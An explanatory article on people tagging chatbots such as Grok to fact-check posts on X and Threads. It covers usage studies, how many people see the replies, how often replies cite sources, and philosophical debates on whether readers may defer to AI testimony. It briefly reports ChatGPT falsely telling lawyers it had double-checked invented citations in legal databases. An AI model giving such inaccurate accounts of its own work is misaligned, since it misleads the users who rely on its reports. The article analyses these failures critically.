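# Public chatbot fact-checks on social media and how far readers should trust them

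## What happens when someone tags a chatbot in a public thread

Public chatbot fact-checking means asking a chatbot, in the replies to a social media post, whether the post is true. The user types the chatbot's account name, such as @grok, next to a question, and the chatbot answers in the same thread, where other readers can see it. The practice became popular on X (formerly Twitter) in 2025, after xAI connected its chatbot Grok to the platform. In May 2026, Meta began testing something similar on Threads. These chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a huge body of text to produce new text, and they can usually also search the web.

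In June 2025, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted genuine, recent photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on floors. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* (2025), 434 replies under the post tagged Grok, and about 68% of those asked it to authenticate the images or explain where they came from. One of Grok's public replies wrongly dated the photographs to 2021 and the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. According to another, a reverse image search had found no exact source, and a user posted a screenshot of that reply with the words "You're sharing fake photos".

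The requester is the person who tags the chatbot, and a bystander is someone who reads the public reply without having asked for it. The operator is the company that runs the chatbot and can change its instructions, sources or training. The verdict is the chatbot's answer on whether the post is true, and it isn't always a plain yes or no. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, sorted Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. About a fifth of the posts they studied received a mixed verdict, and Grok declined to give a verdict on 2%.

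Readers rely on a source when they count on it for something useful, and trust it when they also believe what it says because they think it is competent and aims at the truth. A reader who opens the links in Grok's reply and reads the articles relies on it to find material but may not trust its verdict, whereas one who stops believing a post on seeing the word "false" has trusted the chatbot. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the source is to be right on the kind of question at hand. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, takes roughly this attitude to Grok, strongly advising against trusting it on fast-moving news and war imagery while allowing that its assessments may be right more often than wrong over a large number of posts.

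### From the question to the reply

Most requests start under somebody else's post. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, and in 79.8% of them the requester was replying within an existing thread. In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the requests in a later sample were deeper in the conversation than the first layer of replies. X also puts a button on each post that opens a chat with Grok on the user's own screen, but only a tag produces a public answer.

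A post that asks only "is this true?" doesn't name a claim, so the chatbot needs to see more than that post. xAI's instructions for Grok 4, reprinted in *Don't Change My View* (2025), list tools for analysing X posts, user profiles and links, and mention search results from both X and the web. But these instructions are for the general chatbot and don't specify how much of a thread reaches the account that answers tags. This matters when a request sits ten replies down, because "this" could mean the original post or the latest reply. Mei and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used another LLM to classify the requests. It could not classify many of the vaguer ones from an excerpt of the thread, but the researchers could after reading the whole conversation.

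Grok 4 accepts images as well as text, and users often ask it who is in a photograph or whether AI made it. Mei and colleagues observed some users complaining that it misread their images.

The model then writes its answer a few characters at a time, with each step depending on everything in its input, which includes the question, the post and any search results. Everything else comes from training. If a story broke an hour ago, the model learned nothing about the event in training, and a search can return only what people have published so far, some of it on X and some of it wrong. The chatbot posts its answer without an editor reading it first.

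Grok's reply appears beneath the requester's post, under Grok's own account. Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains that this account follows the same rules as any other, so Grok may be unable to answer where the poster has restricted replies. Heavy demand can also leave a request unanswered. Mei and colleagues found that about 62% of the posts that mentioned @grok between August and November 2025 got a reply.

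When a chatbot does answer, it answers quickly. Bobek and colleagues found a median delay of 2.68 minutes in their spring 2025 data, and Wack and Warren, using data from early 2026, describe the usual wait as a matter of seconds. People were slower to ask, with a typical verification request arriving six hours after the post it concerned.

### The platforms and who may ask

xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, but for more than a year people could use it only in private. On 7 March 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced that users could now reply to a post with @grok, and Heise's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X* (2025) reported the change the same day. One of the first people to try it asked, under a post describing the new feature, whether the feature was real. Grok confirmed that it was.

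Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has an X account, @AskPerplexity, that works in much the same way. Bobek and colleagues describe it as available alongside Grok, and some threads contain both. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed one thread in which both chatbots endorsed a post comparing two Indian states. Another user then worded the question to Perplexity differently and got a different response.

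Meta's version on Threads is newer and smaller. Users can tag Meta AI's account, @meta.ai, in a post or in a reply to someone else's. Engadget's *Hey @meta.ai is that true?* (2026) reported that the test, which Meta calls an "early beta", would open to users in Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, Argentina and Singapore. Meta's example of a question was why people were talking about the World Cup that month, which is more a request for background than a fact-check. Users can mute the account and hide its replies under their own posts.

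Access to Grok has changed several times. In early August 2025 xAI began letting all X users tag it, with tighter limits for those who did not pay. xAI did not disclose the limits. Pluboard's *X puts ‘Ask Grok’ AI replies behind paywall for premium users* (2026) reported that on 12 March 2026 Grok began answering free users with a notice that the feature was for subscribers only. Landymore's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes* (2026) described the same restriction a week later. The restriction has since eased. Wack and Warren, writing in October 2026, state that X limits replies to Premium subscribers only when demand is high.

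It is less clear which plan that now means. SpaceX has bought xAI, and the operator, called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), reorganised its subscriptions on 12 October 2026. The $8 plan is now called Plus, and new customers pay $30 a month for Premium. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) promises free accounts daily access to Grok but doesn't mention tagged replies.

All these limits apply to people who tag the chatbot. Other users can read the answers subscribers get without having a subscription themselves. If demand peaks during big news events, as seems likely, paying users are choosing the questions when the most people are reading.

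### How many people ask, and for what

The largest count comes from *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026), which covers English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on X from February to September 2025. The version that Wack and Warren cite counts 1,555,275 requests. An earlier version counted 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. Many of the requests use the stock phrase "is this true". Indicator, a publication about digital deception, reported from the same research that this was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X.

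Mei and colleagues counted posts that tagged Grok for any purpose and found more than 7.1 million in the last seven days of August 2025. That week was unusual, since the Grok account had just posted a marketing video that drew over 78 million views. Over the three months to mid-November, the average was about 23,000 tagging posts an hour, or roughly 560,000 a day. Grok answered some 314,000 of those a day. Mei and colleagues classed 21.7% of a sample of answered requests as fact-checking, which works out at around 68,000 fact-checks a day. Mantzarlis's estimate for March 2026, tens of thousands of users a day, is in the same range.

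The share of requests that are fact-checks depends on how researchers count them. Bobek and colleagues had an LLM give each request a single label. It classified 17.8% as verification, such as "Is this real?" or "Fact-check this", 36.6% as requests for general information, 12.5% as requests for Grok to take a side or supply arguments, and 9.9% as jokes. Mei and colleagues allowed several labels per request, which raises their figure because a question that both sought information and checked a claim counted as both. Renault and colleagues counted only English-language requests, which may be part of why their share is so much lower.

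Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of replies to Grok from January and February 2026 that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample had 47,899 replies, which implies close to half a million such requests in two months. Nearly 90% of the answered requests asked whether a claim was correct. About 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic, and slightly fewer asked whether someone had really said a quote attributed to them. Wack and Warren also had an LLM judge whether the requests were sincere, and it classified about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag Grok to mock the person they are replying to, or to win an argument.

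Bobek and colleagues also report that 76.8% of users prompted Grok just once, which they interpret as wide but shallow adoption. But the dataset is a sample of replies, and someone who tagged Grok ten times may appear in it only once, so the figure should not be read as the share of people who tried Grok once and stopped.

### Who reads the answers

Few people see a typical chatbot reply. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 impressions and zero likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues checked each reply after 48 hours and found a median of 20 views, compared with 39,304 for the posts at the top of those threads. Most people who see a questioned post therefore never see the chatbot's answer. This is partly because the answers appear well down the thread. The people who tag the chatbot also have fewer followers than the people they reply to, and they arrive hours later, after the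 post has received most of its attention.

In the same data, the mean was 147 views per reply, seven times the median, so a small number of replies must have drawn very large audiences. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer, and together they account for at most 7% of all views. Someone who comes across one of Grok's answers while scrolling through X is therefore far more likely to see a popular one than a typical one.

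Bobek and colleagues conclude that Grok may work more as a private resource than as a public intervention. This seems right for the typical reply, whose few views include the requester's own and perhaps those of people already arguing in the thread. It fits widely read replies much less well. An error that would mislead a handful of people in a typical reply can reach thousands under a viral post. Because most replies get so few views, a study that samples replies evenly will mostly measure answers that hardly anyone read.

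View counts also miss some of the audience. The user who accused Newsom of sharing fake photos used a screenshot of Grok's reply, and the reply's view count does not include people who saw only the screenshot. Mei and colleagues also saw users quote Grok's earlier posts to support a point instead of asking again.

The bystander is in a weaker position than the requester, who chose the question and can ask another. The bystander usually comes across the answer while scrolling and cannot see what the search returned or what the model left out. Often the answer also gives them little to follow up. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or gave a link; 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

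A bystander who reads one reply may also not know that the chatbot gave someone else the opposite answer. Dozens of people may ask it the same question under a popular post, and the replies can disagree, as they did about Newsom's photographs. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), which analyzed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that conflict, documented replies that were inaccurate and that contradicted one another.

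To check the chatbot's answer properly, readers would have to do the fact-check themselves, for example by tracing a photograph to whoever first published it, or by finding the statistics behind a claim and knowing enough to interpret them. Most readers lack the time for this, and on many subjects they lack the knowledge. They still come away believing the post a little more or a little less, even though they mostly don't know how accurate the chatbot has been in the past.

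## Whether a chatbot is a source a layperson may defer to

People learn most of what they know from other people. Hardly anyone, for example, has personally established that smoking causes lung cancer. Philosophers call this source of knowledge testimony, a term that covers any act of telling, from a witness's statement in court to a friend's remark about a new puppy. Deference is believing something because a source says so, without judging the evidence oneself. Most people find it sensible to defer to a doctor, but philosophers disagree about whether people can defer to a machine's output in the same way.

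### Believing what one cannot check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the classic account of how deference can be rational. If a cancer researcher has studied laetrile, a supposed cancer drug, and concluded that it does not work, a patient who has never seen the studies can still have good reason to believe this, because the patient has good reason to think the researcher has done the necessary work. In Hardwig's formula, B (the patient) has good reasons to believe that A (the researcher) has good reasons to believe the claim. This sort of reason is odd because it concerns the researcher and not the drug, and the case against laetrile was just as strong before the patient had heard of the researcher.

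Hardwig thinks laypeople often ought to defer to experts. No one can take in all the evidence in one lifetime, and much of it takes years of training to understand, so a person who tried to work everything out alone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Checking an expert's credentials doesn't make a layperson independent, since a patient who asks other physicians about a cardiologist is relying on those physicians. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team reached a given number in it. But this chain of reliance has to end with people who have the evidence themselves.

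If the best experts disagree, a layperson should normally suspend judgement rather than defer. A layperson may also refuse to defer because they suspect the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to the expert's peers, who can test the argument itself and so need not worry much about the expert's motives.

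On Hardwig's terms, a bystander on X may defer only if somebody has done the inquiry that the claim needs and the bystander has good reason to think so. The inquiry can be short. Hardwig would believe a service station attendant who had checked the oil, without calling the attendant an expert, and many questions people ask Grok are similar. Checking whether a senator said a certain sentence on Tuesday requires a transcript but no special expertise. Dating an unfamiliar photograph is harder, but Grok's replies can look much the same in both cases, so the bystander often cannot tell how much inquiry took place.

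### Trust by default or trust for a reason

Long before chatbots existed, philosophers disagreed about how good a hearer's reasons for believing a speaker must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the two camps reductionist and non-reductionist. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, who look back to Thomas Reid, hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a defeater, a reason to think the statement is false or probably false.

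Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to a hotel while knowing almost nothing about the stranger, or why small children seem entitled to believe their parents, whose record they have had no chance to check. A difficult case for anti-reductionists is the anonymous blogger, since it seems gullible to believe one merely because there is no reason to doubt the blog.

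The two camps are closer on chatbots than this suggests. Reid based his defense of trust by default on human nature, arguing that people are disposed to tell the truth and that their hearers are disposed to believe them, with some sense of when not to. A language model has no such nature, so extending the default to it requires a new argument. The default also lapses once the hearer has a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt what they are told. Anyone who has seen Grok contradict itself under the same post, or read about its mistakes in wartime, has one. Either way, most bystanders need some positive reason to believe the reply.

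Some reductionists would settle for evidence that testimony is generally reliable. The usual objection is that friends who are reliable about their own taste in music may be unreliable about politics. The objection is stronger for a chatbot, which may answer questions about a photograph, a statute and a football score within the same minute. A bystander therefore needs a reason to trust this chatbot on this kind of question. Few people could check enough answers themselves to get one, but they can learn the results from people who have. A strict reductionist would object that this is more testimony. Hardwig, however, allows chains with several links, so a bystander can have good reason to think that researchers have good reason to think that the chatbot is usually right about such questions. Published accuracy tests are therefore useful even to people who will never run one.

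### Whether a chatbot's reply is testimony at all

Many philosophers hold that only persons can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind this view. A testifier must intend to convey something, be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and be able to betray a hearer's trust, not just disappoint it. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions. But people do form beliefs from what chatbots write, and a theory of knowledge should be able to describe this. Freiman and Boaz Miller earlier introduced the term quasi-testimony. Freiman's newer term, AI-testimony, applies to output that an AI generated without direct human involvement, that states a proposition or lets the reader infer one, and that the reader experiences much as if a person had written it.

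Grok's public replies fit this description unusually well because they appear in a conversation among people, under an account name, and in the same layout as everyone else's posts. A recorded train station announcement does not fit it, because a person chose the words in advance.

However, the label does not help the bystander decide what to believe, because under Freiman's full definition a person gains knowledge through AI-testimony only if the statement is true, which is what the bystander is trying to find out. Bell (2026) argues more broadly in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that inventing special concepts for AI does little to settle the important questions. Bell proposes treating the AI as if it were a human testifier, while remembering that this is only a model. A bystander who took this advice might ask how far to believe a stranger who answers thousands of questions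 an hour, on every subject, and mostly without naming a source. Considerable caution seems warranted, although no human stranger has the same mixture of strengths and weaknesses.

Rico Hauswald has asked whether some AI systems could be artificial epistemic authorities. An epistemic authority is a source that is much better placed than the hearer to find out the truth about a subject, and is able and prepared to help the hearer do so. Lange (2025) explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the answer depends on how authority is defined. Philosophers who think that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons will exclude machines. Functionalists, among whom Lange counts Hauswald, care about whether the source is better placed to provide reliable knowledge, and a machine might be. Lange sides with the functionalists, arguing that some AI systems, such as those that read medical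 scans, already serve as authorities. Authority in this sense depends on the person and the subject, so a chatbot could be an authority on how a bill passes through parliament for most people but not for a constitutional lawyer.

In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario and colleagues argue that accuracy is not enough to make an AI system an expert. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge in terms of the knower's intellectual abilities, and hold that expertise requires a kind of understanding that AI systems lack. But they allow that a person who has made an AI system properly their own forms a hybrid agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. A journalist who verifies images professionally and uses Grok to find leads might qualify. A requester who types "is this true?" and leaves the answer unchallenged contributes no understanding, so a bystander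 reading that answer has no hybrid expert to defer to.

How much a source's understanding matters depends on what the reader wants. A reader who wants to learn why a claim is false has good reason to look for a source that understands the subject, but one who only wants to know whether it is false needs only an accurate source. Sailors, for example, defer to tide tables even though the tables have no understanding of tides. Ferrario and colleagues could fairly answer that the people who compile the tables do.

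### The charge of indifference to truth

Several critics of chatbots use the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", which means speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. Lying doesn't count, because a liar tries to say what is false. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that everything a chatbot produces is bullshit in this sense, even the parts that happen to be true. Magnus says that a language model has a model of discourse but no independent connection to the world the discourse is about. Telling it to answer truthfully only adds words to its input, which changes which words are likely to come next. Magnus concludes that a chatbot is "just not the sort of thing which could be an authority". Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reaches the same conclusion in reply to Hauswald.

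This argument contains two claims, one about concern for the truth and one about connection to the world. A chatbot with no concern for the truth cannot be sincere, but many useful sources are not sincere either. Magnus gives the example of believing an online shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. The website has no concern for the truth, but people have reason to believe it because it is connected to the shop's records. So the objection depends on whether chatbots have a comparable connection to their subject matter, which researchers can test.

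Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system can give justified answers without understanding truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. Wyatt, in the talk *Output first*, proposes judging chatbots by the quality of their output instead of by Frankfurt's standard. Hauswald, replying to Mizrahi in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asks in the title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". Nothing in Frankfurt's definition of bullshit rules them out.

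Sincerity still helps a hearer, because a sincere person who is unsure will usually admit it. Magnus points out that a chatbot's confident tone gives no such signal, so the reader has one less clue about which answers to doubt, even if most are right.

Magnus uses chess to illustrate the chatbot's missing connection to the world. A model trained on chess games and general talk about chess may play decently and then make an illegal move, or respond with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. A program that represents the board directly does not make these mistakes. Magnus also discusses a study that points the other way, in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model only on written records of Othello games and found strong evidence that it had developed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training data mixes such records with everything else, including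 analyses of Shakespeare's *Othello*, so irrelevant associations can always cause mistakes. This is a fair reason to expect some errors, but it does not show how many, and the Othello result does suggest that a model can learn about a thing from text that describes it.

The objection also looks different for chatbots that search. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, it answered that it had double-checked in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. Magnus recommends looking in a database for genuine citations. Grok can now do something like this when it searches before answering, so its answers can depend on a particular article published that morning as well as on a model of discourse in general.

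Some of the objection still applies to a chatbot that searches. The model writes the summary and can misstate what an article says. The search results are only more text, as Magnus might point out, but human fact-checkers also work mostly from text, so what matters is where the text came from. In Hardwig's terms, the chatbot is one link in a chain, which may end with a reporter who witnessed the event or an agency that collected the figures. On breaking news, it may end with other people's guesses. A bystander often cannot tell where the chain ends, because most of Grok's answers include no source.

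Magnus also worries that programmers may adjust a chatbot at any time, even between major updates, and that its answers vary with the topic and the wording of the question. This worry is separate from indifference, and searching does not remove it. A good record for one chatbot is no evidence about another, and a record from the spring may not describe the system people use in the autumn. Track records can still be useful, but only for the kinds of question that someone has tested.

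### Who answers for a mistake

Mizrahi also argues that language models cannot be epistemic authorities because they cannot take responsibility or be accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025) make a related argument in *The Testimony Gap*, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an action. They argue that only a moral agent can perform this action, and that machines are not moral agents. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine does harm and nobody is to blame, and Sparrow et al. argue that if there is such a gap, there is a testimony gap too. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* explains that in such a gap there is no culprit, rather than an unknown one, because no human controlled the event or could have predicted it.

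A newspaper that publishes a false fact-check has to correct it and may lose some of its reputation. This accountability gives its editors a motive to get things right, and readers who know this have an extra reason to believe the newspaper. Grok has no such motive, and an apology from a chatbot is not a sign that it will do better. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies because they echo what people say, and that there is reason to doubt they are the kind of agent that can apologise at all.

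Unlike the chatbot, the company behind it can correct the system and can suffer if the system's output embarrasses it. Freiman therefore directs questions of trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the machine, while admitting that responsibility is hard to divide among so many of them. On this view, a bystander who trusts Grok is indirectly trusting its operator, and Hardwig's exceptions for bias and bad faith apply to the operator. The accountability argument identifies an ordinary reason for trust that chatbots lack, but it does not rule out other reasons, such as a long record of accurate answers.

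### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if a chatbot is an authority on some kind of question, the reader still has to decide what to do with the views and evidence she already had. Linda Zagzebski argued that a human authority's word should preempt the hearer's other reasons, meaning that it should replace them rather than be added to them. Lange calls the corresponding view about machines AI Preemptionism. The alternative is the total evidence view, on which the hearer treats the authority's word as a strong reason and weighs it together with her others.

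The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose a chatbot correctly judges 90 out of 100 posts of a certain kind, each either true or false, and a reader judging alone gets 70 right. If she always adopts the chatbot's verdict, she gets 90 right. If she instead overrules it in ten cases where her own reasons seem strong, she gains a correct belief each time the chatbot was wrong and loses one each time it was right. She therefore does better only if the chatbot was wrong in at least six of those ten cases, even though it was wrong in only ten of the whole hundred. She would have to be very good at spotting its mistakes, which laypeople usually aren't.

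The thread under Gavin Newsom's post, where one of Grok's replies wrongly dated the photographs of sleeping troops to 2021, shows how the two views differ. Suppose that Grok has earned authority on the origin of photographs, and that a bystander's cousin in the National Guard had sent her a picture of the same room the evening before. On the preemption view, she should set the cousin's message aside and believe that the photographs date from 2021. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the message against Grok's reply, because her cousin was there and Grok could not have seen the message. She would probably conclude, correctly, that the reply is wrong.

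Preemption looks better for a bystander who has disliked Newsom for years and was sure the photographs were fake before anyone tagged Grok. If he replaces his reasons with Grok's reply, he ends up exactly as confident as Grok's record warrants, whereas adding the reply to what he already thought makes him even more confident of something false. A defender of total evidence will rightly answer that dislike is not evidence and that he should not have counted it. But people often mistake dislike for evidence, and a rule that makes them set both aside protects them from that error. For a bystander who knows nothing about the matter, the two views give the same advice, because he has no reasons to replace.

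The views also need not conflict over evidence about the chatbot itself. If the bystander finds that Grok gave a different answer in another reply, a defender of preemption can treat this as a reason to doubt that Grok is an authority. Preemption only forbids her from using her own evidence about the photographs.

Lange first objects to preemption because authorities can overlook things a layperson knows, as Grok overlooks the cousin's message. Lange thinks this danger is greater with an AI system, because users impressed by its record may assume that it has already considered their reasons. Lange also worries that preemption can trap people in a community that has taught them to trust a bad authority, since it requires them to set aside the reasons that might lead them to question that authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a generally reliable pastor who teaches that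 women are inferior to men. Lange thinks AI systems make such a trap harder to notice, because they show none of the hesitation or incoherence that exposes a bad human authority. This seems less true of public chatbots, because anyone who scrolls through a busy thread may find them contradicting themselves.

The remaining objection is that a person who defers may give up her own reasons and get none in return. Lange's example is a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis over her own reasoning and cannot say what the diagnosis is based on. The problem is less severe for Grok's readers because Grok usually offers at least a sentence or two of explanation, though an explanation that mentions only unnamed reports tells them little. The first objection is the most serious for someone reading a thread, because people often know things about local events that no search would find.

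Lange's own rule is that users should defer to an artificial authority unless they have one of four grounds for holding back:

- the claim lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

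When none of these applies, Lange's reader defers. In routine cases, then, the rule gives much the same result as preemption, even though the two are defined differently.

A reader who applied the rule today would rarely defer to Grok. Grok takes questions on any subject, so it isn't confined to a field in which it has been validated, and researchers have documented repeated errors on wars and breaking news. Lange expects that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities, and names narrow medical imaging systems among those that come close. Preemption applies only to authorities, so its defenders would have no reason to let Grok's reply replace the reader's own evidence. Whichever theory the bystander prefers, she should for now treat the reply as one reason among others and still consider the cousin's message.

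### What a public reply would have to offer

For some of these philosophers, no improvement in accuracy would be enough. If Mizrahi and Sparrow et al. are right, a chatbot cannot be an authority or a testifier as long as it cannot bear responsibility for what it asserts. Ferrario and colleagues would want a competent person involved, perhaps an editor who uses the chatbot to investigate the claim and signs the result. That would be much slower than the service X offers.

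An operator could come closer to meeting Lange's conditions. It would have to show sustained accuracy in a stated field, keep checking that accuracy, and help users notice when one of the reasons not to defer applies. It might publish results for each kind of question, repeat the tests after every update, and have the chatbot decline the kinds of questions it answers poorly. Grok hardly ever declines to give a verdict, which suggests that it isn't limited to questions it answers well.

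For Hardwig's purposes, the reply should show readers whose inquiry it relies on. Links help, but Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that citations alone are not enough. Writing about professional users, they say a user must be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim, see why the system selected it, and challenge the answer, and that the system should make clear when an answer is uncertain or needs checking. A requester can do some of this by asking Grok a follow-up question, but a bystander without a subscription may be unable to, at least when demand is high.

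Magnus wants a clear explanation of why a chatbot should count as a legitimate source, and compares chatbots to Wikipedia, which caused similar alarm twenty years ago. People got used to Wikipedia, but its editors also adopted policies that made it harder to introduce false information. Magnus doubts that anyone knows what the equivalent policies would be for a chatbot, or that chatbot companies would want to adopt them.

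An advantage of a public answer over a private chat is that other people can object to it. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* warns against overconfidence in AI as a central check on misinformation, and favours systems that support public debate among people. A thread on X allows such debate, because anyone allowed to reply to the post can put contrary evidence under the chatbot's answer. But few people see a typical reply, so most threads have hardly anyone to object.

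## Judging a reply by its wording, its sources and the question asked

Someone reading a disputed post often has to choose between the poster's claim and the chatbot's. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined this kind of choice in *Experts*. In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, two supposed experts contradict each other, and a novice with no usable opinion on the subject has to decide which of them to believe, if either. Goldman allows that ability, time or cost may keep the novice from settling the question, and readers on X probably lack time most often.

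Like Hardwig, Goldman thinks a novice can have good reasons for belief that concern the speaker rather than the subject. Suppose someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a voice naming the make and colour of each passing car. Believing the voice seems reasonable until the listener opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The blindfold is a defeater, a reason to stop relying on what the speaker says. A bystander would also have a defeater if they found out that a chatbot had described a video it could not open.

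### The evidence a thread contains

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge the experts, including formal credentials;
- signs of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these kinds of evidence, but a thread contains almost nothing about them. A reply from Grok comes with no tally of its past answers and no qualification in medicine or law. Researchers who test chatbots can supply an appraisal and a track record, but a reader has to leave the thread to find their results. The poster's and requester's profiles may show which side they are on, although the operator's interests are harder to see. A busy thread seems to have plenty of the other two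 kinds of evidence, arguments and agreement.

Some statements in an argument are exoteric, meaning a novice can check them, and others are esoteric, meaning only an expert can. Anyone can look up how a senator voted, but most people cannot check whether a vaccine trial was large enough to detect a rare side effect. When novices cannot check what experts assert, they can still watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, Goldman takes this as some sign that the first knows more.

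Goldman warns against reading much into quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. The warning applies to Grok, which had a median response time of 59 seconds in Wack and Warren's data and can answer a good objection as fluently as a bad one. Having the last word in an argument on X is therefore poor evidence that Grok was right.

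Agreement can mislead too. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from even a thousand followers, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong. A second opinion adds something only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Twenty users who repeat Grok's verdict after reading only Grok's reply are followers in this sense, unlike a user who was at the event and posts a photograph of it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, but accepts that relying on the number of people who agree is often a bad idea. Whether a second chatbot's agreement helps depends on how often the two chatbots make the same mistakes.

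For readers who don't have to make a decision right away, waiting is often the easiest way to check a claim. Goldman points out that a statement may be esoteric now, meaning that a novice can't verify it, and exoteric later, when they can. For example, anyone in the right city can verify a predicted eclipse by looking on the day. Much of what people ask Grok about is like this. Mei and colleagues saw users ask it about a rumour that Donald Trump had died in office, which people could check without a chatbot a few days later.

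Some philosophers think Goldman is too hopeful. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways to choose between experts, judging the issue oneself or judging the experts' reliability, and argues that novices who try to solve the problem will not reliably reach a better justified judgement. This pessimism seems right for an esoteric dispute in which all the evidence comes from the thread, but less so when the reader could check the claim in a few minutes.

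### Why sounding expert no longer means much

Magnus asks how well five of people's usual ways of judging online claims work on chatbots. One is to check whether the source is an established authority, which Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot be because it is indifferent to truth. The others are plausibility of style, plausibility of content, calibration and sampling.

A reply has plausibility of style if it sounds like it was written by someone who knows the subject. Magnus borrows a distinction from the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which is fluency in the language of a field, and contributory expertise, which is closer to real command of it. In people the two tend to go together. Someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually picks up some physics, so a reader can treat that way of talking as modest evidence of knowledge. A language model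 learns the same phrases from text that physicists wrote and can produce them whether or not its answer is correct, so a wrong answer about physics reads much like a right one.

Readers can still doubt a reply because its content is implausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea from the philosophy of science, and it attributed the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knew only the name of the thesis could see that two of the three were wrong. But Magnus thinks an answer's plausibility is no reason to believe it, because a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting something and guessing.

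Calibration means testing a source on what one already knows and then trusting it on the rest. This works for a human expert because it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. But Magnus found that ChatGPT could explain a closely related, much-discussed argument quite well and then give a flatly wrong account of the thesis. Sampling means believing only what several sources report. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once, and that someone who will consult traditional sources anyway has little reason to ask a chatbot.

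The point about style is the strongest, but it doesn't show that chatbots make many mistakes. Magnus says the survey does not prove that chatbots can never be trusted.

Other parts of the argument are overstated. Grok's wording does vary, since some of its verdicts are mixed. Its hedged answers are not necessarily the doubtful ones, but researchers can measure whether they are. The calibration example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, which answered without a search about a label that appears in only a handful of papers. A chatbot that searches might find those papers. Calibration also fails mainly when a reader moves from one topic to another, so a record on many questions of the same kind is less open to this objection. As for sampling, the bystander did not choose to consult a chatbot. The reply is already there, and if it links to a good article, it saves the reader a search.

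### What Grok offers as evidence

A link or a named source matters more than style because it gives the reader something to check. Wack and Warren used an LLM to classify answers, counting one as sourced if it contained a link or named a specific outlet, fact-checker, document or institution. Of the answers, 30.4% were sourced, 59.8% referred only to unnamed material with phrases such as "reports say" or "searches show", and 9.8% gave no evidence.

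This standard is generous. An answer that mentions the World Health Organization counts even if it doesn't identify a document, and the coding did not test whether any source supported the verdict. So 30.4% is roughly the share of answers that tell a reader where to start looking. The share that name a source supporting the verdict must be smaller, unless all of them do. The figure also depends on the LLM's judgement. Wack and Warren had two people check a sample of its verdict coding, but not its source coding.

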